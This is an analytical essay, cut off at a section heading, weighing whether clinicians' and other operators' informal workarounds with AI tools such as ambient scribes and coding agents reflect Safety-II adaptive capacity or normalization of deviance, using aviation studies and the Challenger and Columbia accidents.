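# Operators' workarounds with AI tools: adaptive resilience or normalized deviance?

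## What counts as a workaround with an AI tool

People who use AI tools at work often depart from the official way of using them. They add checks nobody asked for, skip checks their employer requires, adjust what they enter into the tool, or switch to a different tool. Safety researchers have debated for decades whether departures like these keep work safe or lead organizations toward accidents. That debate has mostly been about hospitals, aircraft and industrial plants, but it now also covers the use of AI tools in clinics, offices and software teams.

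For example, a family doctor might work at a clinic that uses an ambient scribe, a program that listens to consultations and drafts the medical notes. The clinic requires doctors to check every draft before it goes into the patient's record. This doctor sees thirty patients a day and jots a few words on paper during each visit. In the evening, the doctor reads the drafts from complicated visits line by line, but only compares the routine ones with the jotted words before signing them. One safety manager would see an experienced clinician focusing limited attention where the tool is most likely to make mistakes, while an equally sensible colleague would see that most notes no longer get the required check, even though nobody decided to drop it.

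Both managers have some evidence. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) reports that AI scribes become less accurate as visits get more complicated, so the doctor's choice of which notes to read is not arbitrary. But *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, cites a study in which 70% of drafts contained at least one error, and those drafts are unlikely to have all come from complicated visits. The approving manager's position resembles Safety-II, the view that safety depends on people adjusting their work to varying conditions. The worried manager has in mind normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which repeated signs of danger come to seem normal and acceptable.

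### Operators, barriers and workarounds

The doctor is an operator, a person who uses an AI tool to do a job. Nurses, pilots, caseworkers and programmers can also be operators. Comparing the draft with the scribbled words is an informal check, a test of the tool's output that operators devise themselves and no procedure requires.

The clinic's required reading of every draft is a barrier, which in safety work means any step or device that stops an error from becoming harm. It can be a strong one. *For the record*, a review covering dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. (Some writers on workarounds use "barrier" for nearly the opposite thing, an obstacle in the worker's way. One step can easily be both.)

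Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers had defined "workaround" so differently that they were not always studying the same thing. After collecting some 300 articles on the subject, the information-systems scholar Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, deliberately defined the word broadly, as a "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" that people make to a way of working to get past something they believe is holding them back. This requires an existing process or policy, a goal (the organization's or the worker's own), an apparent obstacle to that goal, and the ability to think up and carry out an alternative. A narrower definition is enough for AI tools. A workaround is a deliberate departure from the prescribed way of using a tool, made to get past a shortcoming or an obstacle, such as the length of our doctor's day.

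Two of Alter's examples, both older than today's AI tools, show how broad this definition is. Engineering analysts knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluid, so they entered temperatures as though the pipes would run cold, and got correct answers. In five nursing homes, where the ordering software blocked excessive doses of medication, staff entered several smaller doses of the same drug instead of raising the order with the pharmacist or physician. Both groups entered false information to get on with the job, but the engineers were correcting a known fault, while the nursing-home staff were bypassing a safeguard.

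A workaround is different from an error. If the doctor means to read a draft but takes a phone call and signs it unread, that is a slip. Alter excludes changes that come from inattention or mistakes because no goal drives them. Alter also rules out sabotage by outsiders, but allows that a worker's own workaround may be ethically doubtful or even fraudulent, which makes sabotage by employees harder to exclude. Purpose is a more useful distinction for judging safety. An employee who feeds a tool bad input to discredit it is trying to make the work fail, whereas someone working around the tool is trying to get something done, however unwisely.

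Using discretion that the procedure allows is not a workaround. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, clinicians may decide not to use a scribe for a highly sensitive conversation. Emergency physicians at Stanford had more discretion. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, they chose at each visit whether to use the scribe, so typing a note by hand was not a workaround.

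### Work as people imagine it, prescribe it and do it

All of this assumes somebody can say what the prescribed way is. Safety researchers distinguish three descriptions of the same job, and the scribe illustrates each.

Work-as-imagined is how designers and managers think the work is done. A manager might picture the doctor finishing a visit, reading the draft while the conversation is fresh, fixing a word or two and calling in the next patient. Policymakers also imagine how doctors will use the time saved. They hope for more appointments, but family doctors in the focus groups for Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* reported spending it mainly on rest and on cutting their overtime.

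Work-as-prescribed is the way written procedures require work to be done. NHS England requires clinicians to check the scribe's notes "every time it is used", soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and to correct any inaccuracy before it enters the record. Slater, Nomoto and Steen (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Non-Compliance in Complex Operational Systems*, point out that work-as-prescribed carries legal weight, since organizations often treat compliance as proof of diligence and deviation as proof of fault.

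Work-as-done is how work is actually done. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed what clinicians wrote about AI scribes in 162 Reddit threads between 2023 and 2025. One clinician still read and corrected every note. Another agreed that each note needs careful review but added that "in practice this does not always occur", and a third complained that productivity-based pay discourages proofreading. The posters were self-selected and nobody verified their accounts, so the posts show that practice varies but not how often clinicians skip the review.

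Editing records are firmer evidence, but they can't distinguish an unedited note that a physician read closely and found correct from one that nobody read. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians made no changes to 143 of the 960 drafts for which the vendor supplied an editing figure, about 15%. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% of words changed to 69.3%.

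Hollnagel (2017) argues in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* that a gap between procedures and practice is likely because people usually write procedures at a different time and place from the work, with incomplete and partly outdated information. Hollnagel, who writes from the Safety-II side, warns against assuming that the plan is right and the practice wrong, but does not propose simply rewriting the plan to match the practice. The aim is to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits. The existence of a gap therefore does not settle the question for our two managers.

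### Four kinds of workaround

Alter lists many parts of a job that a workaround can change, including the steps, the information and the technology. Most workarounds with AI tools fall into four kinds: adding a check, dropping a check or making it less thorough, altering an input or output, and using an unapproved tool.

Added checks are often small and sensible. Among the 18 data-visualization practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), five picked out a few data points to verify. Five compared summary figures, such as the minimum and maximum, with the source data, and three asked the same AI model or a different one to check the work. Alter counts added steps as workarounds, alongside skipped ones, though many managers would hesitate to call these checks that. Where a procedure invites extra checks, the person making them is simply using discretion.

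A coding agent, an AI tool that writes software and runs commands, often asks permission before it acts. Programmers thin this check when they click through the request without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The sample was not meant to be representative, so the 61% is not an estimate for the whole profession.

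Selective checking, a related habit, means examining some of a tool's outputs and accepting the rest unread. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they checked the output of language models selectively, and 38% said they always verified it. Those participants used the models for study as well as work, and many presumably had no rule to break, unlike our doctor.

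A user can alter the input simply by talking to the scribe at a different time. One clinician in the Reddit threads did not have it listen to the patient, but returned to the office after the visit and dictated a rough note for it to organize. This may well produce a tidier note, but the note will lack anything the clinician forgot to dictate. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more technical case at a university. A staff member wanted colleagues to be able to question Microsoft Copilot about a log of staff-development spending, which the project expected to pass 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty. Copilot could not take in that much at once, so the staff member wrote a script that condensed the log into short reports and gave Copilot those.

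People also alter outputs. Participants in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) described removing the signs of AI use from their work as a skill worth having. NHS England, by contrast, recommends ending a letter with a line saying that an AI tool helped write it. Deleting that line changes no clinical fact, but it removes the next reader's reason to be careful.

The use of unapproved tools is the easiest kind of workaround to define but one of the harder ones to count. Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports a poll of more than 2,100 British family doctors, in which 13% used AI tools from their practice, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves, such as ChatGPT, and 4% used both. The tools doctors obtained themselves were not necessarily forbidden, since a practice may have no policy on them. The position is clearer for AI scribes, because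 NHS England asked family doctors in June 2025 not to use products that fall short of its standards on data and patient safety, according to *AI scribes spread rapidly across UK primary care*.

These kinds mix, and the mixture that matters most is when an added check replaces a required one. The doctor may have started by comparing the draft with the scribbled words in addition to reading it in full, but after some months the comparison is the whole review. The doctor still does some checking every evening and may feel as careful as before, but comparing the draft with the notes can only reveal mistakes about things the doctor thought to write down. Software tests have a similar limit, since they cover only what their writer thought to test. Wu and colleagues cite the same substitution among developers, who found code from agents hard to read and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that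 it was correct.

Replacing one kind of check with another does not necessarily weaken oversight. Wu and colleagues also cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often let the agent act without asking for approval but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have replaced approving each step with watching the work as a whole. Whether that is safer depends on what each kind of check would have caught.

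### What is different about AI tools

Nurses worked around barcode scanners long before anyone worked around an AI scribe. Alter, citing research on those scanners, lists causes such as smudged labels, chewed wristbands and failing batteries. These faults are easy to see, and some AI errors are too. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". The same clinic also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a heart patient's draft note, after the patient had talked about past cancer treatment. That line was fluent and medically ordinary, even though it did not belong in a cardiologist's note.

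A silent failure is a wrong output that gives no outward sign of being wrong. A clinician in *Context Collapse* (2026) complained of small invented details, such as a rise in urine output over three days, that made the story fit together better medically. A hurried reader is most likely to check whether the note makes sense, and these errors pass that check. *For the record* notes that omissions are even harder to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing.

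Older software could also be wrong without warning, but the pipe engineers knew where the fault lay, and their false temperatures worked as long as the program stayed the same. Had somebody repaired it without telling them, those temperatures would have started to produce wrong answers. AI tools change while they are in use. One clinician in Atiku and colleagues' material found that a vendor's formatting changes had made a scribe unusable. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for technology leaders, warns that products built on language models may acquire new functions unintentionally. *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, a comparison of three language models, recommends rechecking AI-written patient materials at intervals for the same reason. A workaround fitted to one version of a tool can therefore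 stop working even if the operator does nothing differently.

The written rules also say little about how to check an AI tool's output. Whether a nurse has scanned a wristband is a yes-or-no question, but it is less clear what counts as reviewing a draft note. Technology leaders in the English health service must "ensure users review and approve any product outputs", and clinicians must check every note, yet NHS England prescribes no general method. It suggests extra steps in special cases, such as having someone who knows the language confirm a translated consultation. It does not specify whether to read the draft against the transcript, what to look for first, or how long a review should take. Operators devised some informal checks simply because they had to review the output and had no set method.

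It also becomes hard to tell when someone has dropped a check. Our doctor could claim to have reviewed all thirty notes, and the signatures would look the same after a glance as after a close reading. In many clinics, an auditor could not compare the notes with the recording or transcript either, because NHS England allows the organization to delete both once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool.

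## The argument that workarounds are adaptive capacity

The manager who approved of our family doctor's selective reading could draw on a developed theory. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on healthcare, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue that hospitals and clinics are safe mostly because staff keep adjusting their work to the circumstances, and that managers who try to eliminate those adjustments will make care worse.

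Many of the adjustments that proponents have in mind, such as a nurse's decision to see the sickest patient first, break no rule. Evidence that adjustment in general keeps patients safe therefore only partly supports the case for workarounds.

### Two definitions of safety

Hollnagel and colleagues use "Safety-I" for the familiar idea that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. Under Safety-I, a safety manager starts from an accident or a known risk, looks for the part that failed, and repairs it or adds a barrier. The method assumes that an organization can be taken apart like a scanner and that each part either works or doesn't. People are the least predictable parts, so they look like the main hazard. According to the white paper, this outlook took shape in industry between about 1965 and 1985, when plants were simpler, and healthcare later adopted it rather uncritically.

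Under Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right while conditions vary. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, Safety-I investigators study the failure, while Safety-II investigators also study what people did the other 9,999 times, because they think nobody can explain the failure without knowing how the job normally gets done. At our clinic, a Safety-I investigator would start with a note that had harmed a patient and ask why the doctor missed the mistake, whereas a Safety-II investigator would sit with the doctor on an uneventful evening and watch how they sign thirty notes.

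The safety engineer Nancy Leveson considers the first half of this contrast a caricature. In *Safety-III*, she argues that purely reactive safety work has never existed, since hospitals don't wait for an outbreak before they sterilize instruments, and engineers keep people in cockpits because people can cope with the unexpected. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) adds that analysts have compared planned work with actual work since the 1960s.

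The objection is probably right about the history. But the white paper's Safety-I does include acting on risks identified in advance, and the paper attributes this outlook mainly to policymakers, managers and regulators, while clinicians mix Safety-I and Safety-II. The case for adaptation also doesn't depend on anyone holding a pure Safety-I view. The objection does remove an easy argument for Safety-II, since showing that Safety-I is inadequate does little to support Safety-II if hardly anybody practises Safety-I.

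Leveson's objection to the phrase "goes right" is stronger. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota and pollute its surroundings on the same day, so more things going right need not mean fewer things going wrong. Similarly, our doctor's clinic could count thirty notes signed by the end of the day as a success without knowing whether any were accurate. Hollnagel and colleagues say that work goes right when it achieves its stated purposes, but a clinic has several purposes, including speed. Leveson instead defines safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable. Anyone who applies Safety-II to an AI tool would likewise do well to specify first which harms are unacceptable.

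### The argument in five steps

Hollnagel and colleagues don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Written procedures cannot foresee every condition in which people will have to work.
2. People therefore adjust what they do, and because they are short of time and information, their adjustments are only approximate.
3. These adjustments are the reason that work usually goes right.
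4. The same adjustments are also the reason that it sometimes goes wrong.
5. So an organization that suppresses them removes a source of its own safety.

### Procedures cannot foresee every condition

The white paper calls a system "intractable" if people only partly understand how it works and if it changes before anyone can finish describing it. An emergency department is intractable, while a drug factory mostly isn't. Nobody could write complete instructions for intractable work, or follow them if they existed. The white paper's example is an emergency doctor who has to read and apply a guideline of fifty or more pages every time a patient arrives with a headache or asthma. Some public health systems technically have more than 2,000 policies in force.

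Clinics that use AI scribes fit this description fairly well, since the software keeps changing and clinicians have to work out for themselves how to review a note.

Still, this premise covers fewer workarounds than it may seem to, because people often depart from procedures in conditions that everyone knew about. Everyone at the clinic expects our doctor's thirty-patient day. The doctor skips the full reading because there isn't time for it, which may be a good reason to change the workload or the rule, but whoever wrote the rule knew that busy days happen. The premise supports inventing checks where the procedure gives no instructions better than it supports skipping checks that the procedure plainly requires.

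### People adjust, but only approximately

In *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022) describe how this looks in an emergency department. The official workflow assumes enough capacity to meet demand. In practice, ambulances arrive in bunches and ward beds stay full, so clinicians order tests early, switch between patients while they wait for results, decide who can wait, and borrow space from an assessment unit. They can't calculate the best arrangement, so they settle for one that is good enough, and some of their choices will look poor in hindsight.

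People thus adjust because they are short of time, and their adjustments are rough for the same reason. Leveson argues that a pilot with twenty seconds left before a crash can't reason from first principles, so airlines train pilots in set responses. Training should also prepare pilots to try something else if the set response doesn't work, but the procedure comes first because somebody worked it out when there was time to think. Hollnagel and colleagues can accept this, since they say that efficiency in the present depends on thoroughness in the past. But it means that the pressure that prompts people to improvise can also make it a bad time to do so.

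### Adjustments as the reason work usually goes right

The white paper's boldest claim is that things go well because people make sensible adjustments, not because they follow procedures. Taken literally, this is too strong. Plenty of work goes well because people follow a sound procedure, and nobody has measured how much of everyday success comes from procedures and how much from adjustments. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that procedures alone would not have been enough.

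Verhagen and colleagues retell an anecdote that supports the modest version. An experienced hospital secretary kept a personal checklist for managing patients' blood-thinning drugs around surgery, though this was not formally part of the job. When a treatment plan departed from standard practice, the secretary phoned the physicians to ask whether they had meant it. Operators now make much the same kind of informal check on AI output. The secretary's practice is an easy case for Safety-II because it added a check without removing one. Our doctor's habit is a harder case because the comparison with the jotted words has replaced the full reading.

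Leveson objects that people can catch problems only if the system gives them a sign that something is wrong, accurate information soon enough to act on, and some means of intervening. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, highly trained operators tried to respond to the emergency, but their adaptability could not make up for the plant's design, because the tsunami had flooded electrical equipment in the basement and the instruments had lost power.

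I'd be wrong to treat this as a refutation, since Hollnagel and colleagues also want managers to provide the conditions that make adjustment possible.

Adjustment is a source of safety only where the tool lets people see its mistakes and correct them. AI tools often fail that condition because their errors can be silent, and by evening a doctor may not remember a visit well enough to notice them.

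Cooper objects to the lack of evidence. Cooper's review of Safety-II and two related movements, grouped under the label "New View", found no published, peer-reviewed study that showed whether their propositions were valid. Cooper also gives a counterexample from deep-sea fishing, where the master of a vessel decides alone and often keeps fishing in increasingly borderline conditions. The risk of a fatal event approaches 1 in 100 per exposure when individuals make such decisions without constraint, and fatal incidents fall by half where the industry has formal safety structures.

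The fishing comparison shows that autonomy with little structure is dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the adjustments people make within a structure, which are what Hollnagel and colleagues defend. They never propose abolishing procedures, though some of Cooper's other targets come closer to that. Cooper also warns that a high success rate can hide much harm. If 99.9% of America's roughly 125 million workers had stayed safe in 2019, 125,000 could have died, but the actual number of fatal injuries was 5,333.

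The complaint about missing evidence has held up better. Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Safety-II, wrote two years later that studies that effectively put it into practice seemed scarce. Researchers have mapped everyday work in many settings but have struggled to show that the mapping improved the work.

### When following the rule is the less safe choice

To defend workarounds in particular, proponents of Safety-II need cases where following the procedure would have been more dangerous than departing from it. Researchers have asked airline pilots about this most directly, although the white paper lists aviation among the well-engineered industries where little adjustment is needed.

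Ankersø and Nielsen (2025), in *When Not Following Procedures Is a Safer Way*, a bachelor's thesis at Lund University, surveyed 39 European commercial pilots to study what they call selective intentional non-compliance. In such cases, a crew deliberately departs from a procedure because it judges that doing so could improve safety. They distinguish this from procedural intentional non-compliance, in which the crew departs for efficiency or convenience. Other writers use the second term more loosely. The Government of Alberta's *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules*, for example, uses it interchangeably with shortcuts, workarounds and violations.

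Nearly 43% of the pilots said they had deviated from standard procedures occasionally or frequently in the past year, and 29% of those gave safety as their main reason. Slater and colleagues report from the thesis that 53% of the pilots who deviated had met situations in which following procedures strictly would have reduced safety margins. They also report that only about a third of the safety-driven deviations had reached the airline's formal reporting system, and that all respondents thought crews should be free to deviate when safety requires it.

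The percentages are based on few people. Of the 39 pilots, about 17 deviated. About nine of those 17 had met a situation where the rule seemed the less safe choice, and about five deviated mainly for safety. Even if the 39 had been a random sample of European pilots, the true share who deviate could plausibly be between about 29% and 59%, and the share of deviators who do so mainly for safety between about 13% and 53%. Slater and colleagues conclude that safety-driven deviation is "neither rare nor marginal", but five pilots are too few to establish that. They also describe the 29% figure for safety-driven deviation as a share of deviations, although the thesis's abstract gives it as a share of pilots.

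A small survey can still support a claim that something happens at all. If even a few of the nine pilots judged their situations correctly, then compliance is sometimes the less safe choice, which is all this step of the argument requires. But the survey recorded only what pilots believed, and nobody checked whether complying would really have reduced the safety margin. Also, about 12 of the 17 gave a main reason other than safety.

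A larger survey suggests that many pilots accept the principle. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Boeing researcher Barbara Holder reported that half of nearly 1,000 pilots would deviate from standard procedures if it increased safety, and 29% would do so if it did not reduce safety. These figures measure stated willingness rather than actual behavior, and the 29% accepted a much weaker standard that a shortcut could meet.

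Cockpit observations provide firmer evidence of how common deviation is. Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, analysed 700 observations from the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command and found at least one intentional deviation on 40% of flights. They suggest that leaders should treat these deviations as a sign of a flawed process, which is the Safety-II response.

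But the largest collection of observations links intentional departures from procedure with more errors. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports on more than 20,000 observed flights at over 70 airlines. Flights with no intentional departures averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, flights with one averaged 3.9, and flights with two or more averaged 7.5. All three groups faced about the same number of outside threats, such as bad weather or difficult clearances, so crews don't seem to have simply deviated more on harder flights.

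This is a correlation, and a careless crew might produce both kinds of error without one causing the other. It also can't settle whether safety-driven deviation works, because observers couldn't ask crews about their motives. If a crew missed a callout several times in a row, observers coded the omission as intentional. Many of the common departures were things like reciting a checklist from memory, which pilots often do to save time. Still, the figures are evidence against treating departures as adaptive by default.

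One flight in Werfelman's article shows that a deviation meant to improve safety can still be unsafe. Air traffic control told a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots on its approach. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and the crew set 126 knots instead. The captain apparently wanted a safer landing. The first officer offered to go back to 160, but the captain refused and never told the controllers, who were directing traffic on the assumption that the aircraft was flying faster than it was. Verhagen and colleagues mention the term "working at cross-purposes" for this pattern, in which an adaptation makes sense locally but not for the system as a whole.

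### Success and failure from the same habits

Hollnagel and colleagues believe that things go right and go wrong in basically the same way. Accidents usually happen because several ordinary adjustments, each harmless on most days, combine badly, so investigators shouldn't expect to find a special malfunction. The conditions that brought the adjustments together may have been brief, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between two departments, and may leave nothing for an investigator to find.

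Leveson finds this claim close to meaningless. Avoiding a collision by braking in time is a different event from colliding because the driver didn't. We already know why brakes usually work, so an investigator should ask why this driver didn't press them in time.

The white paper's claim makes more sense if it is about habits rather than events. The doctor compares thirty drafts with thirty sets of jotted words, and on most evenings this catches whatever matters. One evening, a draft includes an invented detail about something the doctor never jotted down, and the doctor signs the note. The doctor checked the drafts the same way as on other evenings, and the result changed only because the draft was different.

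One of Leveson's own cases fits this reading well. A nurse did not give a medication before surgery because patients having similar operations had never needed it. The hospital then introduced an operation that did require the drug, which made the nurse's usual practice unsafe. Nobody told the nurse, the handover between doctor and nurse didn't cover the change, and everyone involved thought somebody else was giving the drug. The hospital looked into these causes only after the third omission.

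Leveson draws a different but compatible lesson from the case, that the hospital should redesign the handover, the records and the assignment of responsibility. But Leveson also warns that when people skip a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe, when it may have been safe only under the conditions so far. Operators had used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and gradual changes in how they worked with it caused the machine to massively overdose a patient.

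Hollnagel and colleagues ask managers to stay alert to possible failure and to avoid noticing only good outcomes. This advice is sensible, but in giving it they concede Leveson's point that studying what goes right cannot by itself show where the danger begins.

### What suppression would remove, and what adaptation hides

The white paper therefore concludes that organizations can't manage safety by constraining normal work, because the constraints would also prevent the adjustments that make work succeed. Leveson replies that constraints are sometimes right, even when they can cause harm. Airlines lock cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In the Germanwings crash, the lock helped a suicidal copilot keep the captain out, but such cases are much rarer than the danger the lock protects against.

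Even if this reply is right, suppressing a workaround has a downside, and managers should find out what it is before they act. If the clinic forced our doctor to read all thirty drafts in full without allowing more time, the doctor would probably read the complicated ones less carefully. That could do more harm than good, depending on how many errors are in the notes that the doctor now skims.

Another objection is that workarounds cause harm because they succeed. When operators quietly make up for a tool's faults, managers see only that the work gets done, so nobody repairs the tool. The pilot survey offers tentative support for this, since pilots either didn't report about two-thirds of the safety-driven deviations or had forgotten whether they did. Ankersø and Nielsen suggest that pilots may fear punishment or come to see a successful deviation as normal. Montgomery (2025), in *The Normalisation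 of Deception*, also found that anxiety led some European pilots in insecure employment to manipulate the safety reports they did file.

The university project that used Microsoft Copilot illustrates both sides of the dispute in an office setting. Lee and colleagues describe it in the first person, from the viewpoint of the staff member who wrote the script that condensed the spending log. They argue that generative AI tools are unfinished by design, so fitting them to a particular job is part of putting them into use. On this view, writing the script was part of integrating the tool rather than a deviation.

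They openly acknowledge the script's drawbacks. The staff member developed it privately, creating a shadow system, which does part of the work of an organization's official systems but lies outside its oversight. The script also hid the limitation it was compensating for. And although the project was meant to let non-technical colleagues work with the data themselves, they now depended on code that a technical person had written.

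Much of the effort went into office politics. By the staff member's account, a manager publicly questioned the author's job title, and a senior leader insisted that the project cost nothing and go through central approval. Lee and colleagues call this effort invisible labour and describe it as emotionally demanding. This is a single case, told by someone with a stake in the dispute. More importantly for safety, the paper shows that the workaround made the tool usable but reports no test of whether Copilot's answers were right, and a summary can leave out rows that a colleague later asks about.

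The labour matters because people have a limited capacity for it. Verhagen and colleagues describe "decompensation", in which a system uses up its capacity to adapt, for instance during a surge in demand, and then fails. Each adjustment may have seemed effortless while there was slack. Our doctor's evening reading works as long as the doctor has the energy to recognize a complicated visit, and a month of extra patients could drain that energy even if the procedure stayed the same.

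Defenders of Safety-II can fairly answer the charge of concealment by arguing that hidden adaptations should be brought into the open, and that suppressing them is likely to hide them further. Lee and colleagues want organizations to set up channels through which users can show their adaptations without political risk, and Slater and colleagues want reporting systems to collect successful deviations as well as failures. But this answer depends on people being willing to report, and the pilots' habits give little reason to expect that. Ankersø and Nielsen also warn, in Slater and colleagues' summary, that deviations made for safety can turn into deviations made for convenience over time if nobody examines them.

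### Which adjustments to keep

The white paper contrasts the two outlooks sharply but calls them complementary. It keeps a place for Safety-I because it accepts that most adverse events are simple enough to handle in familiar ways. Verhagen and colleagues try to say where each outlook belongs. Standard routines and checklists suit repetitive, predictable work, such as in a highly specialized clinic with many similar patients. More varied work, such as caring for patients with several illnesses, needs room for judgment, and extra barriers there may only add complexity.

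Using an AI scribe is hard to classify because signing a note is among the most repetitive things a doctor does, but the conversation behind it may not be repetitive at all.

Verhagen and colleagues also identify where Safety-II becomes hard to use. Its best-known method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, maps the tasks in a piece of work and how variation in one affects the others. The white paper recommends it as a way to "dampen" variation that may lead to bad outcomes and amplify variation that may lead to good ones. But the method gives little guidance on how to dampen variation except by constraining what people do, which is the Safety-I approach. Verhagen and colleagues suggest practical first steps, such as asking what was ordinary about an incident, or discussing cases that went well at the meetings where doctors review deaths and complications. These steps would help a hospital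 understand the adjustments its staff make, but not decide which ones to stop.

That gap follows from the argument itself. If the same adjustments produce both success and failure, the outcome doesn't show whether an adjustment was sound or reckless. The fact that people must adapt doesn't show this either, because it applies equally to the secretary with the checklist and the captain who ignored air traffic control. Telling those two cases apart requires a further test, which Safety-II's premises don't supply. Until the manager at our clinic has one, Safety-II gives her good reasons to watch how the doctor reviews notes, but no way to decide whether the doctor should continue.

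## The argument that workarounds are normalized deviance

The colleague who worries about our doctor's unread notes can point to organizations where a practice worked for years and then killed people. The best-documented example is NASA, the American space agency, which lost two space shuttles and their crews 17 years apart. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain the first loss, and investigators later used it to explain the second. People now apply it to almost any shortcut at work, although NASA's engineers had mostly followed their rules.

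### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber O-rings meant to keep hot gas inside the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

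By then NASA had known for years that the O-rings were eroding. Vaughan's *System Effects* dates the first erosion to the second shuttle flight. The design allowed for none, so engineers treated it as a warning. They studied the damage, calculated how much the joint could stand, made a small fix and classed the remaining risk as acceptable, and the next shuttle came back safely. A reader's comment under the forum post *normalization of deviance* lists the steps of this cycle in Vaughan's book: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. Each time, engineers compared new damage with what they had last accepted instead of with the original design. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) likens the engineers' accumulated experience to an elastic waistband that expanded to hold larger and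 larger departures from the design.

Vaughan argues that competent people missed the stretching because the signs of danger were misleading. Some signals were mixed. Flights with little or no damage followed a damaged one, so the latest fix seemed to have worked. Other signals looked weak. In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three nights of unprecedented cold, and engineers later found that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second, the backup. They judged that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again, and testing how cold affects the seals remained a low priority. When cold was forecast a year later, the Thiokol engineers strongly suspected a danger but had no test data. Erosion also became routine once it was frequent, which suggested that the joint was behaving as predicted.

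Vaughan attributes NASA's willingness to keep flying while belief in the seals grew to what she calls a culture of production, in which cost and schedule had become as much a part of good engineering as technical soundness. The White House and Congress had tightened NASA's budget, and the agency needed regular launches to secure its funding. NASA still halted flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but not to investigate an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) reports that a manager of the booster project told her the parachutes took up far more of each day than the joints did. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas eroded O-rings cost very little.

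### The review that ratified the slide

Before every shuttle launch, NASA engineers had to defend their risk assessments in a Flight Readiness Review, a procedure for catching this kind of mistake. The review had four tiers and was open, formal and deliberately adversarial, but it never stopped the shuttle from flying with eroded seals.

Vaughan attributes this failure to structural secrecy, the way an organization's structure keeps the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it. Everyone involved knew about the erosion, so nobody had to hide anything. At the lowest tier, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. The top tier got two pages and a ten-minute presentation, which left out the contradictory data and the doubts. Senior officials had no analysis of their own to check against what the project groups sent up, so they approved it. At the next review, their approval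 became part of the evidence that the seals were safe.

A US House committee concluded in 1986 that the reviews had worked as designed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes the committee's reasoning that no such review could be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that project managers had already accepted. The board adds that because everyone responsible had to sign, in effect no one was accountable. NASA's safety staff were in no position to object either, because they depended for money and authority on the organization they were supposed to check and couldn't run their own tests. The outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally.

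### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing.

Foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight in 1981. Because designers had expected some wear on the tiles and budgeted for replacing them, NASA treated the damage as a maintenance issue. In October 2002 a shuttle took the largest foam strike yet. Managers gave it a lower classification than earlier strikes of the same type and let the deadline for corrective action slip until after Columbia's flight.

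While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" but didn't explain how. The engineers therefore had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. They needed the pictures to prove the danger. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

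The board found few differences between the organizational causes of the two accidents. This finding is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, even though her book came out seven years before the second accident, because she testified to the board, joined it as a researcher and wrote a chapter of its report (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*). However, the astronaut Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, also noticed "echoes" of the first accident in the second, and NASA's former booster manager sent Vaughan an email headed "Déjà Vu All Over Again!"

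### What became normal was a reading of the evidence

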